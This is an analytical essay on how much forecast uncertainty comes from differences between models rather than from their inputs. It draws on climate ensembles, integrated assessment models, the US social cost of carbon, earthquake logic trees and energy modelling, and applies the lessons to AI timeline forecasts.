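A multi-model ensemble measures structural uncertainty well only if its models cover the plausible structures. Tebaldi and Knutti call the usual collections "ensembles of opportunity" because they contain whatever models research groups had the interest, money and computer time to run. Each group also tries to build the best model it can rather than the most extreme one the evidence allows, so Tebaldi and Knutti think the range across models is probably a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

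The models also resemble one another. Many use similar grids, the same theoretical arguments for small-scale processes and the same observations for tuning. Some include whole components from other models. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall. They found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models that use versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model.

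In *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, Kuma et al. (2023) traced the code of climate models and found 12 main families. The genealogy covers 167 models, according to the Earth science magazine Eos. In *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks’*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) count 3 model configurations from one family in the third round of the main international comparison, 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth. If every configuration gets equal weight, a family gains influence as more groups adopt its code. Weighting by family or by shared code reduced the difference in climate sensitivity between the fifth and sixth rounds.

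Shared errors limit how much adding models to an ensemble improves its accuracy. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 30 models is only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

Treating agreement as evidence can then produce far too much confidence. One method that Tebaldi and Knutti review gives extra weight to models that match the present climate and to models whose projections are close to the weighted average. For summer warming in the Mediterranean by the end of this century, 48% of the models projected more than 4 °C and 14% projected more than 5 °C. The method gave these two outcomes probabilities of 100% and 0%. Critics objected that the models might agree because of their common ancestry. Kokotajlo made a much milder adjustment of the same kind when he narrowed his AC forecast.

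### Six economic models with the same inputs

The most direct comparison comes from climate economics. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) used six integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the climate together. The models differ greatly. DICE treats the world as a single economy, while MIT's IGSM has 16 regions and a detailed simulation of the climate.

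Gillingham and colleagues varied three inputs: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity. Running the larger models thousands of times would have taken too long, so each modelling team ran 125 combinations, using five values of each input. The researchers then fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results and ran a million random draws of the inputs through each formula. The inputs varied by the same amounts in all six models, around each team's own central values.

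They report the standard deviation of the models' averages as a fraction of the total standard deviation. Squaring that fraction gives the between-model share of the variance.

| Quantity | Ratio of standard deviations | Between-model share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
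| Climate damages, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

The three inputs produced most of the variance in everything in the table except the social cost of carbon (the harm, in money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide). For temperature in 2100, the standard deviation across the models' averages was 0.26 °C, compared with 0.95 °C in total. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that researchers who measure uncertainty by the spread across models leave most of it out.

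Two older studies give a similar result for temperature, although they used different inputs. *Towards a definition of climate science* (Lucarini, 2002) describes two groups that each ran Monte Carlo simulations of warming from 1990 to about 2100 with their own model. One got a median of 3.1 °C with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9 °C, and the other got 2.3 °C with an interval of 1.1 to 4.5 °C. In an equal mixture of the two, disagreement between the models would account for roughly 14% of the variance.

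### How far the result depends on the inputs

The social cost of carbon stands out because Gillingham and colleagues did not vary the assumptions about how much harm each degree of warming would do. Economists disagree about this, but the researchers left it out because half of the six models don't calculate damages at all. In the three that do, the median cost per ton was $18 in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND, mainly because FUND assumes much less harm. If each model had sampled a wide range of assumptions about damages, much of that disagreement would have appeared inside the models instead of between them.

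The between-model share for economic output is low partly because of the study's design. The models treat technology so differently that no single parameter could represent it in all of them. Each team therefore adjusted its own technology parameters until output per person grew by the required amount. This made the inputs comparable, but it also removed any differences between the models in how much growth a given improvement in technology would bring.

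The calculation also counts only the differences between the models' averages. An extra degree of climate sensitivity raises the temperature in 2100 by about 0.4 °C in one of the models and by almost 1 °C in another. Suppose these two models both project 4 °C of warming at the central sensitivity. Their averages match, so the between-model variance is zero. But if the true sensitivity is 2 °C higher, one projects 4.8 °C and the other about 6 °C. The actual results were similar, with the six medians between 3.6 and 4.2 °C and the 99th percentiles between 5.6 and 7.2 °C.

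Wider input distributions give the parameters a larger share of the uncertainty. The distribution for economic growth mattered most, and it came from a survey that 13 economists completed. Halving the standard deviation of all three inputs would raise the between-model share for temperature from 7% to about 24%. The models' central projections may also be too similar. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that modellers had revised their models after earlier comparisons and ended up with similar baselines.

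Six models are also too few to measure disagreement between models precisely. Even if they were independent draws from a bell curve of possible models, a 95% confidence interval for the between-model share of the temperature variance would run from about 3% to 33%. Parameters would still account for more of that variance, but the 7% estimate is very uncertain.

### The US government's pooled estimates

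US agencies have used a pooled distribution of this kind to set policy. In 2010, an interagency group used three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, to choose four official values for the social cost of carbon. According to its 2013 *Technical Support Document*, three of the values were averages across the models, at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. The fourth was the 95th percentile across all three models at a 3% discount rate, to represent unusually high damages.

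According to Gillingham and colleagues, climate sensitivity was the only uncertain input the group matched across the models for its formal analysis. Even so, the 2013 estimates for 2015 averaged $38 a ton with a 95th percentile of $109, and the distributions differed substantially between models.

The method of combining the models makes a large difference here. In their summary, Gillingham and colleagues average the models' percentiles (quantile averaging), which gives an 80% interval of $6 to $23 and a 95th percentile of $27 for the social cost of carbon. An equal mixture of the same three distributions would have an 80% interval of about $1.50 to $27 and a 95th percentile of about $35. Almost all draws above $35 would come from DICE, so changing that model's damage assumptions would move the mixture's estimate of "unusually high damages" much more than a similar change to either other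 model.

Pooling can also make a number hard to explain. *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*, a technical assessment of the three models, found the official estimates difficult to interpret because they combined so many economic scenarios, uncertain parameters, regions, types of damage and models. The group did keep the discount rate, which determines how much future harm counts today, separate. For emissions in 2020, raising the rate from 3% to 5% lowers the official average from $41 to $13. Economists disagree about the right rate partly on ethical grounds, and averaging over discount rates would have hidden that choice.

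### Logic trees for earthquakes

Engineers designing a dam or a power station need to know the yearly chance that an earthquake will shake the site harder than the structure can withstand. Seismologists disagree about both the equations and the parameter values for estimating that chance, and they put both kinds of disagreement on one diagram, called a logic tree. The alternatives at each fork have weights that add up to 1. One fork might have different equations for how shaking weakens with distance, and the next might have different values for the largest earthquake a nearby fault can produce. Each path from the trunk to a tip is a complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it.

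Here is an invented tree with two equations, weighted 60% and 40%, and two equally likely maximum magnitudes.

| Equation | Maximum magnitude | Weight of path | Yearly chance of damaging shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 30% | 0.10% |
| First | 7.5 | 30% | 0.14% |
| Second | 7.0 | 20% | 0.20% |
| Second | 7.5 | 20% | 0.30% |

The weighted average is 0.17% a year. Each path's yearly chance already includes luck, such as when the next earthquake happens. The differences between the paths represent what seismologists don't know, and seismologists can calculate how much each fork contributes to those differences. In this example, the choice of equation accounts for about 77% of the variance between paths and the maximum magnitude for 19%. The remaining 4% arises because the magnitude matters more under the second equation. At another site the proportions could easily be reversed.

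A logic tree is a mixture that shows each choice between models as a fork, such as the choice of growth curve in Lifland and Jurkovic's model. The tree doesn't make the models independent, though. Seismologists often fit rival equations to overlapping records of past earthquakes, so adding another similar equation may change the weights without adding much knowledge.

### Ranking a modelling choice with the other inputs

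In energy modelling, *Detail or uncertainty?* (Yliruka, Moret and Shah, 2022) treated a modelling choice as one more random input. Its model finds the cheapest way to heat the homes of Winchester, in southern England, while cutting emissions by 2050. The choice was whether to divide the district into 1, 10 or 49 areas, and each option had a probability of one third. The other 34 inputs included fuel prices, equipment costs, heat demand and the discount rate.

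The researchers picked 24 random starting points. From each one, they changed the 35 inputs one after another and recorded how much each change moved the result, which took 864 runs. For each input, they averaged the size of these movements, ignoring direction, and divided by the standard deviation of the result. This ranks the inputs but doesn't measure each one's share of the variance.

The discount rate mattered most for the total cost, and the number of areas hardly affected it. But the number of areas mattered more than any other input for the capacity of the gas, electricity and heat networks between areas. Networks have to meet peak demand, and averaging a dense neighbourhood with a sparse one understates the peak, so the coarser maps made the networks too small. For carbon emissions, the number of areas came third. Whether structure or inputs mattered more therefore depended on which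 result was being calculated.

The ranking also depends on how wide a range modellers give each input. Yliruka and colleagues based their gas price range on 2010–2020, so prices could fall up to 38% below the reference value but could not rise above it. Including 2021 would have raised the upper limit to 106% above the reference value. A modeller relying on recent data before the 2021 price rise could have concluded that gas prices hardly mattered.

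Map detail is a mild kind of structural uncertainty because everyone agrees that 49 areas are more realistic than one. The only objection to the extra detail is computing time. The finest version took up to three hours per run, and the coarsest took about a second. The growth curves in timeline models, by contrast, are rival claims about the world, and more computing time would not show which is right.

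### Does the result carry over to AI timelines?

For AI timelines, the share of variance that comes from differences between models can be almost anything, depending on what counts as a model. Lifland's two models of April 2025 had medians 28 and 44 months away. Their 80% intervals are so wide that the difference between them accounts for no more than about 3% of the variance in log time. This looks like an even stronger version of Gillingham and colleagues' finding that uncertainty about inputs matters more than differences between models.

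But both models contained the same mixture of three growth curves, so the first calculation counted disagreement about the curve as uncertainty inside each model. If each curve counts as a separate model instead, the choice of curve accounts for roughly 40% of the variance in the earlier simplified version of the time-horizon model.

With so few timeline models, any measurement of their disagreement is very rough. With three independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the true between-model variance would run from about a quarter of the measured variance to 40 times it. Timeline models aren't independent either, since several of the best-known ones come from the AI Futures Project. Climate science has a dozen code families from research centres around the world, yet Tebaldi and Knutti still didn't trust the spread across models to show the full uncertainty.

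Long-range forecasters also lack a record of past outcomes to show how much weight to put on each model. Tebaldi and Knutti report that combining models improves forecasts of seasonal weather, crop yields and malaria, where researchers can compare many forecasts with what happened. Projections of the climate decades ahead have no such record, so researchers judge the models by how well they simulate the past and present. This test is limited because many climate models reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, and an error in one component, such as how fast the oceans absorb heat, can cancel an error in another. Timeline modellers have only a few years of data on time horizons, uplift and revenue to test against, and no equivalent of the laws of physics to limit which equations are plausible.

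AI forecasters have one advantage in that several of them expect their milestone within a few years. Its arrival would rule out some models, but a single date can't show whether an 80% interval was the right width.

In AI forecasting, as in these other fields, which kind of uncertainty is larger depends on the quantity being forecast. The choice of growth curve greatly affects both tails of a timeline forecast, but it has much less effect on a forecast of next year's time horizon, because the three curves have barely diverged by then.

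A comparison like Gillingham and colleagues' would be harder to run on timeline models, because the models take different inputs. Modellers could copy the economists' solution and adjust each model until effective compute grows at the same rate in all of them. But the comparison would then leave out one of the modellers' main disagreements, which is over how much AI will speed up that growth.
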